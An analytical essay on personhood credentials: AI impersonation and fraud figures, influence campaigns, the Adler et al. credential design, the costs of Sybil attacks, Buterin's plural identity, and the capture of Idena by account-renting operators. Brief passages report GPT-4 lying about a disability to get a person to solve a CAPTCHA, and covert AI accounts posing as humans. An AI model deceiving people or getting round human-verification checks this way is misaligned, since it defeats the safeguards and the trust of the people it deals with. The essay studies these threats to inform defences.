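DiResta lists other frauds in which proof of personhood would fail for similar reasons. North Korean workers have used AI in job interviews to get remote positions at American companies. They are real people, one per job, so an employer would have to verify their legal identity to catch them. Scammers have also asked Meta's support chatbot to add their email addresses to other people's accounts, then reset the passwords and taken over the accounts. If those accounts had carried personhood credentials, the credentials would have remained after the accounts changed hands. A service can limit this by asking for fresh proof before a sensitive action, but it also has to secure its account recovery procedure.

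### How much of the money is lost to AI

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which collects reports from victims in the United States, recorded nearly $21 billion in losses for 2025. About 22,000 complaints mentioned AI, and they accounted for roughly $890 million of those losses, a little over 4%.

Impersonation is a much larger category than AI fraud. Business email compromise, in which criminals pose as an executive or supplier to redirect a payment, accounted for about $3 billion of the FBI's total. Criminals ran this scheme with ordinary emails long before deepfakes existed. The US Federal Trade Commission separately received reports of nearly $3 billion in losses to impostor scams in 2024. Neither figure measures the effect of AI, though people selling identity systems have an incentive to cite them as if they did.

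The AI figure is also unreliable because it depends on victims recognising AI and mentioning it. Someone who never realised that a voice was cloned will report an ordinary scam, and someone else may blame AI for a scam run by a convincing human. Much of AI's contribution is also invisible to victims. For example, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scammers who used ChatGPT to make their messages more engaging and less obviously the work of a non-native speaker. The true share is therefore probably above 4%, but these figures don't show by how much, and a single year's count can't show a trend.

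### Influence campaigns that few people noticed

Governments have used fake accounts for years, and AI reduces the work of writing their content. In October 2026, OpenAI described a Russian and an Iranian campaign whose accounts it had banned (The Record, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). The Russian operators ran a front research centre in Latin America, staffed by locals who apparently didn't know who they were working for, and used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents. Some of the claims spread far enough that officials had to deny them. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. They also posted AI-written comments on social media, which appear to have attracted little attention.

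The most effective parts of these campaigns borrowed credibility from an institute with real staff, official-looking documents and outlets that already had readers. The comments, which come closest to the feared swarm of artificial people, were the least effective. A Russian campaign that OpenAI had exposed in August similarly promoted a supposed think tank based in Israel and falsely attributed work to real academics, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*. Paganini (2026), in *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*, notes that the campaign needed neither dramatic deepfakes nor a viral army of bots.

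Investigators have repeatedly found that covert campaigns using AI reach few people. In an early OpenAI report covered by The Decoder, some networks used AI to reply to their own posts, and none attracted much interaction from real people. In June 2026, OpenAI described a Chinese-origin campaign against American data centres as important because of its target, not because of any apparent effect on public opinion.

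Different credentials would have caught different parts of these operations. Digital signatures would have helped the academics whose names appeared on other people's work, because readers could have checked whether the named author had signed it. They would have helped less with the leaked documents, since genuine leaks are often unsigned too. The seven Iranian journalist personas would have had trouble getting past an editor who verified their legal identity. A personhood credential would have stopped one operator from playing all seven, though seven operators could still have played one each. It would not have helped against the Latin American research centre, because the staff were real people acting in good faith. Readers needed to know who owned the centre and paid its staff, and no credential for individuals shows that.

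### What the detected cases leave out

These incidents leave room to doubt that AI impersonation is routine. Most reported fraud losses have no known connection to AI, and most of the detected propaganda failed to attract an audience. The Reddit experiment took place in a forum where people had asked strangers to change their minds, and the matplotlib attack drew worldwide coverage partly because it seemed unprecedented. Counts of automated web traffic don't settle the question either.

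Estimates of automated activity exist for particular controversies, but they are fragile because they rely on guesses from how accounts behave, and AI can imitate human behavior. When the restaurant chain Cracker Barrel abandoned a new logo after an online backlash in 2025, one analysis that DiResta cites attributed 44.5% of the posts in the first 24 hours to automated accounts. DiResta adds that many real people clearly shared the opinion, so automation may have changed how large the majority looked without creating the complaint.

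The main answer to the sceptic is that detected cases are a biased sample. Between February 2024, when it began reporting such cases, and October 2025, OpenAI (2025) disrupted and reported more than 40 networks that broke its rules. It can only find people who use its products, and it is more likely to find the careless ones. An operator running a downloaded model on their own hardware doesn't appear in its records. This bias makes operations look rarer than they are, and it may also make them look less effective if the more skilled operators avoid detection. But we don't know how many cases go undetected, so the bias isn't evidence that there are many.

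The incidents are better evidence that AI can impersonate people than that it often does. Convincing text was already cheap to produce in 2024, and forum members practised at picking apart arguments didn't spot it. That is a reason to expect more impersonation as models improve, and to start on systems that take years to deploy. It is a weaker reason to accept costly or intrusive checks now, particularly as a personhood credential would have made a clear difference only where one person was running many accounts. Even a good measurement of how common covert accounts are would probably miss the most convincing ones. The 13 Zurich accounts that got past Reddit's filters, for example, were still active when the researchers handed over the list.

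## The 2024 proposal for personhood credentials

In August 2024, 32 researchers from OpenAI, Microsoft, Harvard, Oxford and about twenty other organisations made the case for personhood credentials. Adler and colleagues defined what such a credential has to do but did not present a finished system. They left open who should issue it, partly because they disagreed about whether to build on government documents, biometrics or people vouching for one another. Several of them worked for companies that build or invest in digital identity technology. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also co-founded the company behind World ID, though the paper explicitly endorses no particular system. DiResta is one of the 32, so her 2026 essay isn't independent support for the proposal.

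### Two trends, two requirements and two assumptions

The proposal responds to the two trends behind the first two premises of the case for building early. The paper calls AI's improving imitation of people "indistinguishability" and its falling cost and easier availability "scalability". The two matter most in combination. A perfect imitation that cost as much as a hired person would barely help fraudsters, who can already hire people, and existing filters are best at catching cheap, clumsy bots. But even clumsy bots can do damage where nobody looks closely. In 2017, bots using much cruder methods than today's AI submitted nearly 18 million comments to an American regulator's consultation on net neutrality.

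Adler and colleagues set two requirements for a credential system. The first is that each issuer gives a person only one credential, so it has to check at enrolment whether the applicant already has one. Credentials also have to expire or need regular re-authentication, so that a stolen or sold one doesn't work forever. The second requirement is unlinkable pseudonymity: the holder appears at each service under a different pseudonym, and nobody can connect the pseudonyms. Either requirement is easy to meet alone. A national identity number limits people to one each but makes them traceable everywhere. Throwaway email addresses are hard to link, but one person can create many of them.

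The design also relies on AI being unable to pass as a person offline or break strong cryptography. The offline step can be indirect. Co-author Tobin South said in MIT's *3 Questions* that applicants have to show up in person or have a relationship with the government, such as a tax number. A passport can serve because its holder once had to go through in-person steps to get it.

How the issuer checks the passport matters a lot. Many passports contain a chip with state-signed data, and software can verify the signature. AI can fake a photograph of a driving licence, so an issuer that accepts one loses the protection of an offline check. The offline step also doesn't stop AI from getting human help. In one test, GPT-4 persuaded a person to solve a CAPTCHA by pretending to have a disability. A person could similarly enrol and then let an agent use the credential. The assumption about cryptography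 has looked weaker since December 2026, when AI found flaws in some of the methods now in use.

### From enrolment to a pseudonym

Adler and colleagues sketch one way to build the system, using a public list of keys and zero-knowledge proofs.

1. The user's phone picks a large random number, which it keeps secret, and computes a public key from it.
2. The user gives the issuer evidence of being a person, such as an identity document, a biometric scan or vouches from people already enrolled.
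3. The issuer checks that it hasn't accepted the same evidence before. If the evidence is a tax number, it marks the number as used.
4. The issuer adds the user's public key to its list of valid keys. It doesn't need to record whose key it is.
5. When the user signs up to a forum, the phone computes a pseudonym from the secret and the forum's name.
6. The phone sends the pseudonym with a zero-knowledge proof that it comes from a secret matching some key on the issuer's list. The proof doesn't reveal which key.
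7. The forum verifies the proof and looks for the pseudonym among those it has already seen. If it finds a match, this person already has an account.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, writes the pseudonym as H(*s*, app_name) in *Does digital ID have risks even if it's ZK-wrapped?* (2025). The secret is *s*, and H is a hash function, which scrambles its input in a way nobody can feasibly reverse. The same secret and app name always give the same pseudonym, and changing either gives an unrelated one.

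Another suitable function can be computed by hand. It raises a number representing the site's name to the power of the user's secret, then takes the remainder after division by 47. In this example, the forum's number is 4 and a review site's is 9. Alice's secret is 7 and Bob's is 10.

| | Secret | Pseudonym at the forum | Pseudonym at the review site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 7 | 28 | 14 |
| Bob | 10 | 6 | 7 |

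If Alice tries to open another forum account, her phone has to send 28 again, because the proof in step 6 fails for any other number. If the forum bans 28, she can't return under a new name. But if the forum and the review site compare records, the forum has 28 and 6, the review site has 14 and 7, and nothing shows which numbers belong to the same person. With numbers this small, the sites could try every possible secret until one turned 4 into 28, but real secrets are far too large for that.

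This privacy is weaker in one respect than the privacy of Chaum's blind signatures, which keep users anonymous even from an attacker with unlimited computing power. Here, anyone who later learned to reverse the function could recover Alice's secret from an old pseudonym and use it to find her accounts elsewhere.

The same method allows finer limits. If the phone combines the date with the service's name, each holder gets one new pseudonym a day, which a service could accept for one free trial or one vote. A forum that allows three accounts per person can let the phone include the number 1, 2 or 3 and prove that it is in that range without revealing which number it used. The forum then can't tell that the three accounts belong to the same person. The device tokens that Apple uses in place of CAPTCHAs can't enforce such limits, since they hide whether two tokens came from the same source.

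Losing the phone is harder to deal with. If the issuer hasn't recorded whose key is whose, it can't tell which one to cancel, and a replacement would leave two valid credentials in circulation. Adler and colleagues suggest backup codes, or credentials that expire so quickly that an old one hardly matters. But if renewal creates a new secret, everyone the forum has banned can return after renewing. If the secret stays the same, a thief who has copied it can keep using it. An issuer can reduce these problems by storing more about its users, but that gives them less privacy.

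### What 10,000 accounts would cost

Free accounts are very cheap to create in bulk. By 2010, people were already solving CAPTCHAs for as little as a dollar per thousand, according to Porcelli (2026), in *Clear Human Web*. As an illustration, suppose an attacker wants 10,000 accounts on a forum, and each costs one cent, including the solved CAPTCHA, an email address and everything else needed. The total is $100. If the forum instead requires a credential and allows one account per holder, the attacker has to find 10,000 people willing to rent theirs out. At an assumed $5 each, that costs $50,000.

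The attack pays if

*N* × *v* > *N* × *c* + *F*

where *N* is the number of accounts, *v* is what an average account earns before the forum closes it, *c* is the cost of obtaining one and *F* covers fixed costs such as software. When *F* is small, the attack pays if an account earns more than it costs. A spammer who earns 20 cents per account takes in $2,000. That is a good return on $100 and a terrible one on $50,000. A fraudster who can earn $200,000 by using the accounts to talk up a share price will still go ahead.

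Bans make the difference larger. If the forum finds and closes all the accounts every month, free sign-up lets the attacker start again for another $100. With credentials, the same people can't sign up again, so the attacker needs 10,000 new people each month.

The limit is looser if people can hold credentials from several issuers. If the forum accepts four issuers and allows one account per credential, 2,500 people can supply all 10,000 accounts. The attacker still pays the same total for the credentials if people charge $5 for each one, though there are fewer people to recruit, but the cost falls by three-quarters if each person charges $5 for all four.

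| | Free sign-up | One issuer | Four issuers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People to recruit | 0 | 10,000 | 2,500 |
| Cost of 10,000 accounts | $100 | $50,000 | $12,500–50,000 |
| Earnings per account needed to break even | $0.01 | $5 | $1.25–5 |
| People needed for a year with monthly bans | 0 | 120,000 | 30,000 |

Adler and colleagues accept this loss because they think a system with a single issuer is dangerous. Three credentials per person are far less useful to an attacker than a hundred. A service can also choose issuers with little overlap, such as two states that each enrol only their own residents. Issuers that rely on the same type of identity card could check privately whether another issuer has already accepted a particular card.

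The result depends mostly on the rent, which nobody can set by design. Adler and colleagues expect it to be high because an honest person gives up a lot by selling their only credential. Their argument is convincing for an outright sale but much less so for renting out a single sign-up. Someone who never uses the forum loses nothing by renting out their sign-up there, and the privacy protection makes renting safer because a ban can't follow them across unlinkable pseudonyms. Adler and colleagues foresee "authentication farms", where people verify accounts and hand them over to AI, and operators on Idena did rent people's credentials. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026), an analysis of the cost of Sybil attacks, likewise concludes that such systems keep their guarantees only to the extent that people can't resell or share the credential.

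### Why not charge for accounts instead?

A $5 sign-up fee would cost the attacker the same $50,000 without any new infrastructure, but honest users would have to pay it too, whereas a credential can be free for them. This is Adler and colleagues' main complaint about payments. Requiring a credit card without charging it would exclude the many honest users who have no card, and attackers can get virtual ones.

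Buterin agrees that payment isn't enough and gives a more general reason. Suppose votes cost money and one user has ten times another's resources. The richer user can buy ten times as many votes, and each vote is worth ten times as much to them because they have ten times as much at stake. They therefore stand to gain a hundred times as much from voting and will put far more effort into it. Charging also makes no sense for anything meant to reach everybody, such as a small free allowance of a service.

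Requiring a phone number hinders skilled attackers less, since software can now acquire numbers and handle the one-time codes in bulk. It also makes people easier to track, because they give the same number to many services.

Detecting AI-generated content is unreliable because people who run a downloadable model can sometimes delete the watermarking step from its code. Even a perfect detector would flag some honest users. Adler and colleagues give the example of a man who has lost his voice and makes phone calls with an AI copy of it, but companies block him as a suspected scammer. A personhood credential could help him prove that he is a real person.

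Document checks come closest to the proposal's goal, but they collect far more data than is needed to show that someone is a real person. Criminals can also fool them without AI by buying photographs of real people holding up their own passports.

Adler and colleagues don't claim that credentials would replace all of this or end deception. Someone could still use an AI to run a romance scam through their dating profile, but they would have only one profile rather than hundreds, and they couldn't open another if the site caught them. Adler and colleagues also suggest that AI agents could use their principals' credentials to show that they act for a real person. A service could then suspend a principal who ignored the harm their agent did. Anyone suing over that harm would still need the principal's name, which the credential hides.

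### What the authors expect if nobody builds it

The fifth premise of the case for building early is a forecast that institutions under pressure will turn to invasive identification. Adler and colleagues see a significant risk that AI agents, including those of malicious actors, will overwhelm other activity online before institutions are ready. Some institutions might then tie legal names to online activity unintentionally, because using the same document everywhere can create that link. Adler and colleagues also expect people to start distrusting strangers online by default, which would hurt some groups more than others.

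The paper's example of an invasive system is a 2024 Chinese government proposal to tie online activity to legal identities. This is a weak example because a government that wants such a record has reasons to build one whether or not bots are a problem. A company or public agency that would prefer not to hold anyone's passport is a better example, since it might choose a personhood credential if one existed.

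The forecast also leaves open whether a private option would replace the invasive one. A platform that profits from knowing its users' names may keep asking for them. Adler and colleagues therefore want governments to decide where services should have to accept a personhood credential instead of identification. Without such a rule, building the technology early might do little to prevent the outcome they fear.

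### Exclusion, issuers and pressure to enrol

About 850 million people have no official identification, and 3.3 billion have no official digital identity for online transactions. A credential that depends on government documents would at first leave many of them out, and refugees would have particular trouble getting or keeping one. Adler and colleagues recommend using credentials for optional parts of a service and keeping the basic service open to everyone. They also point out that a new issuer might reach people whom current systems exclude. Whether those people could use their credentials would depend on which issuers services accepted, and the most trusted issuers are likely to be those that demand the most evidence.

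The issuer gains a lot of power over both groups. It can refuse people credentials, and a hostile government could deny them to dissidents. It may be able to decide which services can use its system. It can also issue credentials to people who don't exist. Unlinkability makes this fraud harder to catch, because a service that receives 10,000 valid proofs cannot tell that they all came from keys the issuer made up. Auditors could compare the number of keys with the number of people enrolled, but people would have to trust the auditors. An intelligence agency with access to an issuer would pay almost none of the rent in the earlier example.

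Interviews suggest that people have similar worries. For *Personhood Credentials: Human-Centered Design Recommendation Balancing Security, Usability, and Trust*, Ide and Sharma (2025) interviewed 23 people, nearly all from the United States and Europe, most of whom hadn't heard of personhood credentials. One feared that a small group of issuers would have power "that can be abused later". Another had heard of World ID's privacy guarantees but preferred email or traditional verification because she knew what data those kept. Others saw benefits, including a woman who earned money from online surveys and thought that bots were taking her places in them.

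The participants preferred government identification as the basis for a credential in most settings, such as banking and healthcare, but not for social media or AI chatbots. This complicates the proposal because social media is among its main uses and government documents are the easiest basis for a credential. The sample was small, and an unusually high share (65%) had a background in technology. People who know less about technology might be even more suspicious, or might not think about who issues the credential.

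Enrolment would be voluntary under Adler and colleagues' plan, but one of their own arguments suggests that life without a credential could become difficult even if no law required one. They cite an economic result called unraveling. If honest parties can easily prove that they are trustworthy, most of them will, and everyone else comes under suspicion. Adler and colleagues count this as an advantage when AI agents have to show who backs them, but the same effect applies to people. Someone who stays unverified because they distrust every issuer looks just like someone with something to hide, and this suspicion grows as more people enrol. The authors do warn that readers might discount unverified people's posts or even treat them as disinformation.

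### Buterin's case against one identity per person

In a 2025 essay, Buterin accepts the cryptography and the need for some form of identity, but he argues that most of the remaining risk comes from the rule of one identity per person. That risk applies equally to systems based on iris scans and passports, and zero-knowledge proofs don't remove it.

Pseudonymity usually requires more than one account. Many people have one account under their own name and another that their employer or family doesn't know about, and an ordinary person can get about five Google accounts without much trouble. Services could preserve this by allowing each person several unlinked pseudonyms, but Buterin expects most to allow only one permanent account per person because that suits their business. People would then have less pseudonymity in practice than they do now, even though the system never revealed their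 names.

Coercion makes this worse. A government or employer can demand the secret *s*, compute the person's pseudonym at every service and look up everything they have done there. Buterin points out that the United States already requires some visa applicants to make their social media accounts public. Today, an applicant can avoid mentioning an account, but they couldn't hide one whose pseudonym was generated from a secret they had handed over. Coercion would be harder, though still possible, if each service took part in computing its users' pseudonyms, so that users couldn't prove theirs without its help. Every service would then have to stay online.

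Errors also matter more when each person can get only one credential. Some people have no identity documents, some have two citizenships, and injuries can make a biometric scan fail. A hostile intelligence agency could create millions of fake identities. Privacy technology doesn't solve these problems because they aren't about privacy.

Adler and colleagues anticipated part of Buterin's argument. They also reject a single issuer, and they ask whether people should sometimes have a right to several verified pseudonyms. But they want a known limit on the number of credentials per person. Buterin thinks any known limit is risky, because if everyone has exactly five identities, a coercer can demand all five.

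### Plural identity

In Buterin's ideal system, *N* identities would cost *N*². This follows from the voting example, in which ten times the resources produced a hundred times the benefit. If the first identity costs $1, five cost $25, which a person who wants a few pseudonyms can afford. Ten thousand cost $100 million, compared with $50,000 for the rented credentials.

Quadratic pricing works only if the seller knows how many identities the buyer already has. An attacker who poses as 10,000 separate buyers pays the first-identity price each time, for a total of only $10,000. It therefore requires much of the identity checking that it was supposed to relax. Buterin admits that the ideal is hard to achieve and proposes "plural identity", a system with no dominant issuer, as the closest realistic option.

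One version is explicit and relies on people in a community vouching for one another, as on the network Circles. Someone can build a reputation under a pseudonym in one community and use their real name in another. The other version is implicit and already exists. Most services accept several forms of identification, and most people have some but not all of them. Each additional form takes much more effort to get, but a coercer can't assume that any particular person has a fixed set. Someone whose eyes can't be scanned may still have a passport. These benefits disappear if nearly everyone has the same form of identification, because services can then demand that one alone. Buterin considers this the biggest danger of identity projects that aim to be universal.

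Adler and colleagues note that a person with several separate social circles may be able to get a credential from each, which they see as a weakness of vouching and Buterin sees as a strength. The extra credentials give an ordinary person useful pseudonyms, but they also give a patient attacker extra identities, and AI agents could make it easy to maintain friendships in many circles at once. Douceur's result about colluding members also applies, because a few fake members can vouch for many more. How many identities a person should be able to get depends on what they are for, since a second account on a discussion forum does little harm but a second vote in a close election is a serious problem.

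Published replies to Buterin have mostly agreed with him. The trade publication Biometric Update presents his essay partly as a criticism of World, the project behind World ID. But Buterin thanks members of World's team and suggests that such projects could supply the first verified members of larger vouching networks. In *ZK Won't Save Us*, McMullen, the head of the identity company Billions.Network, agreed that identity must stay plural and that encryption can't fix coercion built into a system's architecture. Companies like McMullen's have an interest in a market without a dominant issuer.

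IPTF, an Ethereum group, has since described how plural identity might work in practice. In its *resilient plural identity*, a person might vote in an online organisation under one identity, carry out institutional transactions under another and post in a research forum under a third, each based on different evidence. The system can also combine weak signals, as Human Passport does when it scores applicants for grants. But IPTF concedes that weak signals such as email addresses are easy to forge at scale. Combining several of them raises an attacker's cost only by the sum of their prices, which is far short of a quadratic increase.

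### From requirements to definitions

The 2024 paper states its requirements in words. *A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood* (Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues, 2026) turns similar requirements into formal definitions using an ideal functionality, an imaginary, perfectly trustworthy party that does exactly what the system should do and reveals nothing more. A real protocol is secure if an attacker can achieve nothing against it that they couldn't achieve against the imaginary party. The definitions cover unlinkability across contexts and resistance to Sybil attacks, and the paper gives efficient protocols that meet them. A security proof covers only the protocol, so it can't show that an issuer examined its applicants properly or that a holder hasn't rented out their phone.

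Choudhuri and colleagues also combine the two sides of the argument about plural identity. Authorities issue personhood credentials to establish uniqueness, and people issue one another relationship credentials to record reputation and real-world contact. LF Decentralized Trust's *Proof of Personhood in Action* describes a demonstration that uses the same two types of credential. In it, a company, university or community confirms that someone is a unique person within its own ecosystem, so a company and a university could each confirm the same person as unique.

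Porcelli, writing in November 2026, still describes personhood credentials as a concept and framework that nobody has deployed, and notes that no trusted issuer has been named. His alternative uses the identity data that European states will put in digital wallets. It lets each person appear as at most *k* visitors to a site within a set period, and he treats people who rent out their proofs as one of seven kinds of adversary. However, the version he thinks can be deployed with those wallets uses blind-signed tokens instead of pseudonyms, so a site can tell that a person vouches for each visitor but can't recognise someone it has banned. Reducing *k* to one would require a reusable zero-knowledge proof and a separate pseudonym for each site, which Porcelli says can't yet be deployed.

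## Idena: what happened when one person had one vote

Idena, launched in August 2019, is a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly without a central operator. Most blockchains give influence to whoever has the most computing power or coins. Idena gave every verified person one vote and a roughly equal share of newly created coins. It verified people with tests instead of documents or body scans. The tests kept bots out for almost three years, but by May 2022 about two dozen operators controlled at least 40% of the accounts, with real people passing the tests for them.

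### Everyone tested in the same two minutes

Idena had no information about its participants, so it couldn't check whether a newcomer already had an account. It relied on timing instead. Every one to three weeks, participants all over the world logged in at the same scheduled moment and had two minutes to solve six puzzles, which left little time to solve them for a second account. Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman's *Compressed to 0*, the main study of Idena, reports anecdotes suggesting that a few unusually quick people could manage two accounts and a very few could manage three, but no more.

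Each puzzle showed four pictures in two orders, only one of which told a story, such as flour becoming dough and then pancakes. Participants made the puzzles from pairs of random words, and the answer most people chose counted as correct. An account could get a vote after its owner passed two rounds, and it lost its status if its owner kept missing or failing rounds.

Bots did not get through in the period that Ohlhaver and colleagues studied, from August 2019 to May 2022, but they probably could now. *FLIP Reasoning Challenge* (Plesner, Kuzhagaliyev and Wattenhofer, 2025) tested AI models on puzzles from Idena's early rounds. People had answered 95.3% correctly. The best single model, GPT-4 Turbo, got 77.9% using only machine-written captions of the pictures, and 15 models combined got 85.2%. Idena required 75% for "Verified" status, which carries a vote, and 92% for the higher "Human" status.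 Models from 2024 could therefore reach the lower threshold on average, and newer ones have become much better at visual puzzles. The tested puzzles predate August 2022, when Idena started adding noise to the pictures to confuse image recognition, but noise probably would not stop current models.

Once a program can solve the puzzles, the timing rule fails too, because a thousand copies can take the test in the same two minutes. *Digital Personhood* (Ford, 2022) avoids this by applying the rule to physical gatherings. People would meet in many places by the same deadline, and each would receive one token on the way out. Software can't attend and nobody can attend twice, but people have to show up in person.

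### Finding out who held the keys

Operators took over Idena accounts without needing AI. During 2020, groups of accounts began sending their rewards to the same address at the same time, and the coins then went to exchanges and never came back. Modified versions of Idena's software also appeared, which hid the private key from the person solving the puzzles. In December 2020, a Russian operator told the Idena team about a "human pool" of more than 500 people who were paid in local currency to take part or recruit others.

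Nobody could count such pools at first because each account ran on its own server and looked independent. In March 2021, Idena allowed accounts to join a pool openly and share one server. This made many pools visible but also cheaper to run. *IIP-5* (midenaio, 2022), one of the proposals through which Idena changed its rules, puts the price of a rented server at about $7–10 a month, so a pool of 500 accounts saved roughly $3,500–5,000 a month by sharing one.

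Ohlhaver and colleagues combined Idena's public transaction records with community discussions and private messages from operators. They examined by hand all 31 pools that had ever had more than 100 accounts, looking for signs that someone other than the participant held the private key. One sign was a batch of accounts joining or leaving a pool at the same time or one right after another. Another was an account handing over coins it had earned before joining, even though the pool had not yet done anything for it. Every pool showed the first sign, and nearly all showed the second. Transfers between pools suggested that some had the same owner, so the researchers counted 23 operators across the 31 pools.

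| May 2022 | Share of accounts | Share of rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Three largest operators | 19% | 24% |
| All 23 operators | at least 40% | 48% |
| All pools with more than 15 accounts | 61% | 70% |
| Accounts outside any pool | 27% | 18% |

Each of the first three rows includes the one above it. Eleven months earlier, accounts outside any pool made up 62% of the network, and pools of more than 15 accounts made up only 22%. The true share under outside control in May 2022 was probably above 40%, because another 84 pools with about a fifth of all accounts were not examined. Their wallets were also nearly empty, as one would expect if operators regularly cashed out.

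The evidence that operators held the keys is strong. The evidence is weaker for the study's further claim that most of the people behind the accounts were "puppets" who didn't understand what they were giving up. Ohlhaver and colleagues based this claim partly on finding no advertising for key-holding services and no complaints from cheated customers, both of which they would expect if people had knowingly hired someone to manage their accounts. Some participants may still have preferred a small, reliable payment to running a server and selling coins. Others clearly couldn't have made an informed choice. An Egyptian operator posted a video of children taking part, and it is unclear whether anyone paid them or whether they thought it was a game.

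Two of the three authors own Idena coins, and one of those two founded the project. They have a reason to stress that the puzzles worked, but little reason to invent the pools. Whether the participants understood the deal also matters little for counting independent people, because one operator decided what all their accounts did.

### What a verified person cost

Operators paid people outside the blockchain, so Ohlhaver and colleagues could not measure how much. They instead assumed local median wages, which they estimated at $0.72 an hour in Indonesia and $2.18 in Russia. A round took about 15 minutes including preparation, so at those wages a person would have earned between 18 and 55 cents per round, while the median reward for an account was $14.

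As with the rented forum accounts, the business is profitable if an account earns more than it costs. An operator with 500 accounts who pays each person a generous $1 and has negligible other costs would keep $6,500 a round at the median reward, and $300 at $1.60, the lowest reward in the period.

A participant who knew about the $14 and could easily collect it would have asked for most of it. One who had never heard of the coins, or couldn't sell them, might accept anything better than a local wage. Adler and colleagues expected high rents, but many people on Idena apparently didn't know they had anything to give up, so the price depended on their other options rather than the credential's value. A system like this can verify that a real person is behind every account and still end up with very few independent accounts.

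Idena's protection against selling accounts may have encouraged renting. The network locked 20% of each account's earnings as a deposit, and withdrawing the deposit destroyed the account. A seller who kept a copy of the key could therefore take the buyer's money, then withdraw the deposit and destroy the account. The buyer would also have had to solve the puzzles every few weeks. Paying the original person to solve them each round avoided both problems, as long as only the operator held the key.

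Ohlhaver and colleagues conclude that a market in accounts is a sign of weak protection, and that renting follows once selling becomes difficult. They cite 2023 reports of Chinese sellers offering World ID credentials from countries such as Cambodia and Kenya, allegedly for $30 in one case.

### The redesign of May 2022

The operators captured much of Idena's money but almost none of its votes. When Idena allowed open pools, it gave each pool one vote, however many accounts the pool had. In May 2022, pools with more than 15 accounts had 61% of the accounts and about 2.4% of the votes, while accounts outside any pool had about 89% of the votes. Idena had protected its elections from the operators by giving up one person, one vote. However, a large pool could release its accounts just before a vote and immediately regain their voting power. *IIP-3* (Zen, 2022) proposed closing this loophole.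 Ohlhaver and colleagues found no case of a pool using it.

The financial damage was harder to contain. Operators sold their coins immediately, which pushed down the price, and as pools grew they left a smaller share of the rewards for everyone else. In May 2022, Idena abandoned equal rewards and began to pay people partly for locking up coins. *IIP-4* (midenaio, 2022) gave an account with *s* locked coins a weight of *s*^0.9 and divided a reward fund in proportion to the weights. In the proposal's example, an account with 100 coins earned 3.4% per round and one with 100,000 coins earned 1.68%. Locking coins gave their owner no extra votes. midenaio argued that it would support the coin's price and that larger deposits would make it riskier to buy an identity.

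The exponent, *p*, was a compromise. Someone who divides a fixed number of coins equally among *n* accounts multiplies their total weight by *n*^(1−*p*).

| Exponent *p* | Gain from using 10 accounts | Gain from using 500 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none |
| 0.9 | 26% | 86% |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as much | 22 times as much |

An exponent of 1 treats every coin equally, so it favours the rich. A lower exponent helps small savers but also rewards anyone who controls many accounts, which was the problem Idena was trying to solve. midenaio rejected an exponent of 0.5 because large pools would dominate. Buterin's quadratic pricing also rewards anyone who controls many accounts.

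A second change, proposed in July 2022, applied the formula to the payments for maintaining the ledger. By then, about 40 servers represented 8,000 accounts, and many independent users had switched off their own servers because the rewards didn't cover the cost. In midenaio's simulation of one round, the change raised the share of these payments going to the 618 people who ran their own server for a single account from 5.5% to 21.6%. However, the 25 of them with the largest deposits would have received over 40% of the group's share, and the 419 with the smallest would have earned slightly less than before.

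Two of the three largest operators' networks later shut down, after this and further rule changes, so the redesign may well have made renting less profitable. People still tried to game the rewards. *IIP-12* (midenaio, 2023) described people who got an invitation from a wealthy member, verified an account, closed it to cash out the newcomer's rewards and looked for another invitation. It proposed locking those rewards for ten rounds.

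### Credentials that pay nothing

Most proposed uses of personhood credentials don't pay people for holding one, but Idena did. This greatly affects demand for rented accounts. An Idena operator only had to collect the rewards, which arrived automatically for each additional account, but a forum account is worth renting only to someone who has found a way to profit from it. The spammer in the earlier example earned 20 cents per account, barely enough to pay an Indonesian participant for 15 minutes.

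The evidence about supply carries over better. One Russian operator recruited over 500 people and an Indonesian operator built up more than 1,400 accounts within a year, even though people had to repeat the task at fixed times, which is harder than approving a single sign-up on a phone. The $5 rent assumed earlier for a forum account may therefore be too high where an attacker can recruit in poor countries, although rents would probably be higher for a service that accepts only credentials from a rich country's government. People would guard a general personhood credential more closely than an Idena account, which had little use outside Idena, but this would deter them more from selling the credential than from renting it out for a single sign-up.

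Idena's experience applies most directly where each verified person receives something an operator can resell. World ID's founders have discussed paying a universal basic income through personhood credentials, which would offer much larger rewards than Idena did.

### Getting a credential back

Idena's credentials already lapsed without regular re-authentication, as Adler and colleagues call for. This helped discourage sales, but operators could hire the same people again. Biometric re-authentication would make it harder to send a substitute, but operators could still pay the credential's original holder to look into a camera.

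Another remedy is to let the person who enrolled cancel the credential and get a new one, so that a buyer can never be sure of keeping it. Idena participants who had their own key could do something similar by withdrawing the deposit and leaving, but those who had never seen their key had to start again with a new account. An issuer that recognises people by their documents or bodies could replace the credential for them too. Replacement works well against an outright sale, but an operator who pays people after each use loses little when one of them leaves, and participants who are content with the payment have no reason to leave. Idena also tried to alert participants with watermarks on the puzzle pages, but very few responded.

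Cryptographers have proposed proofs that someone has unrestricted use of a private key. These would prevent people from selling a software-enforced promise to vote a certain way. But Ohlhaver and colleagues point out that the proofs don't show that the right person has the key, so an operator who had held it from the start would pass.

Ford proposes a remedy for both coercion and vote buying. Each person at a gathering would go alone into a booth and come out with one real token and several decoys. All would appear to work, but only the real one would count, and only its owner would know which it was. Someone who demanded or bought a token could never be sure of getting the real one. This suits secret ballots, because nobody sees whether a particular vote has counted. It would not have helped on Idena, where an operator could have seen which accounts received rewards.

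## World ID: proof of personhood by iris scan

World ID is the most ambitious attempt so far to give every person one anonymous credential. Tools for Humanity, a company co-founded by Sam Altman and Alex Blania, launched it in July 2023 under the name Worldcoin. Idena had to retest everybody every few weeks because it had no information about its participants, but World checks each person once, using a camera called the Orb. It keeps a coded record of each person's irises to recognise anyone who tries to enrol again.

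### From the Orb to the registry

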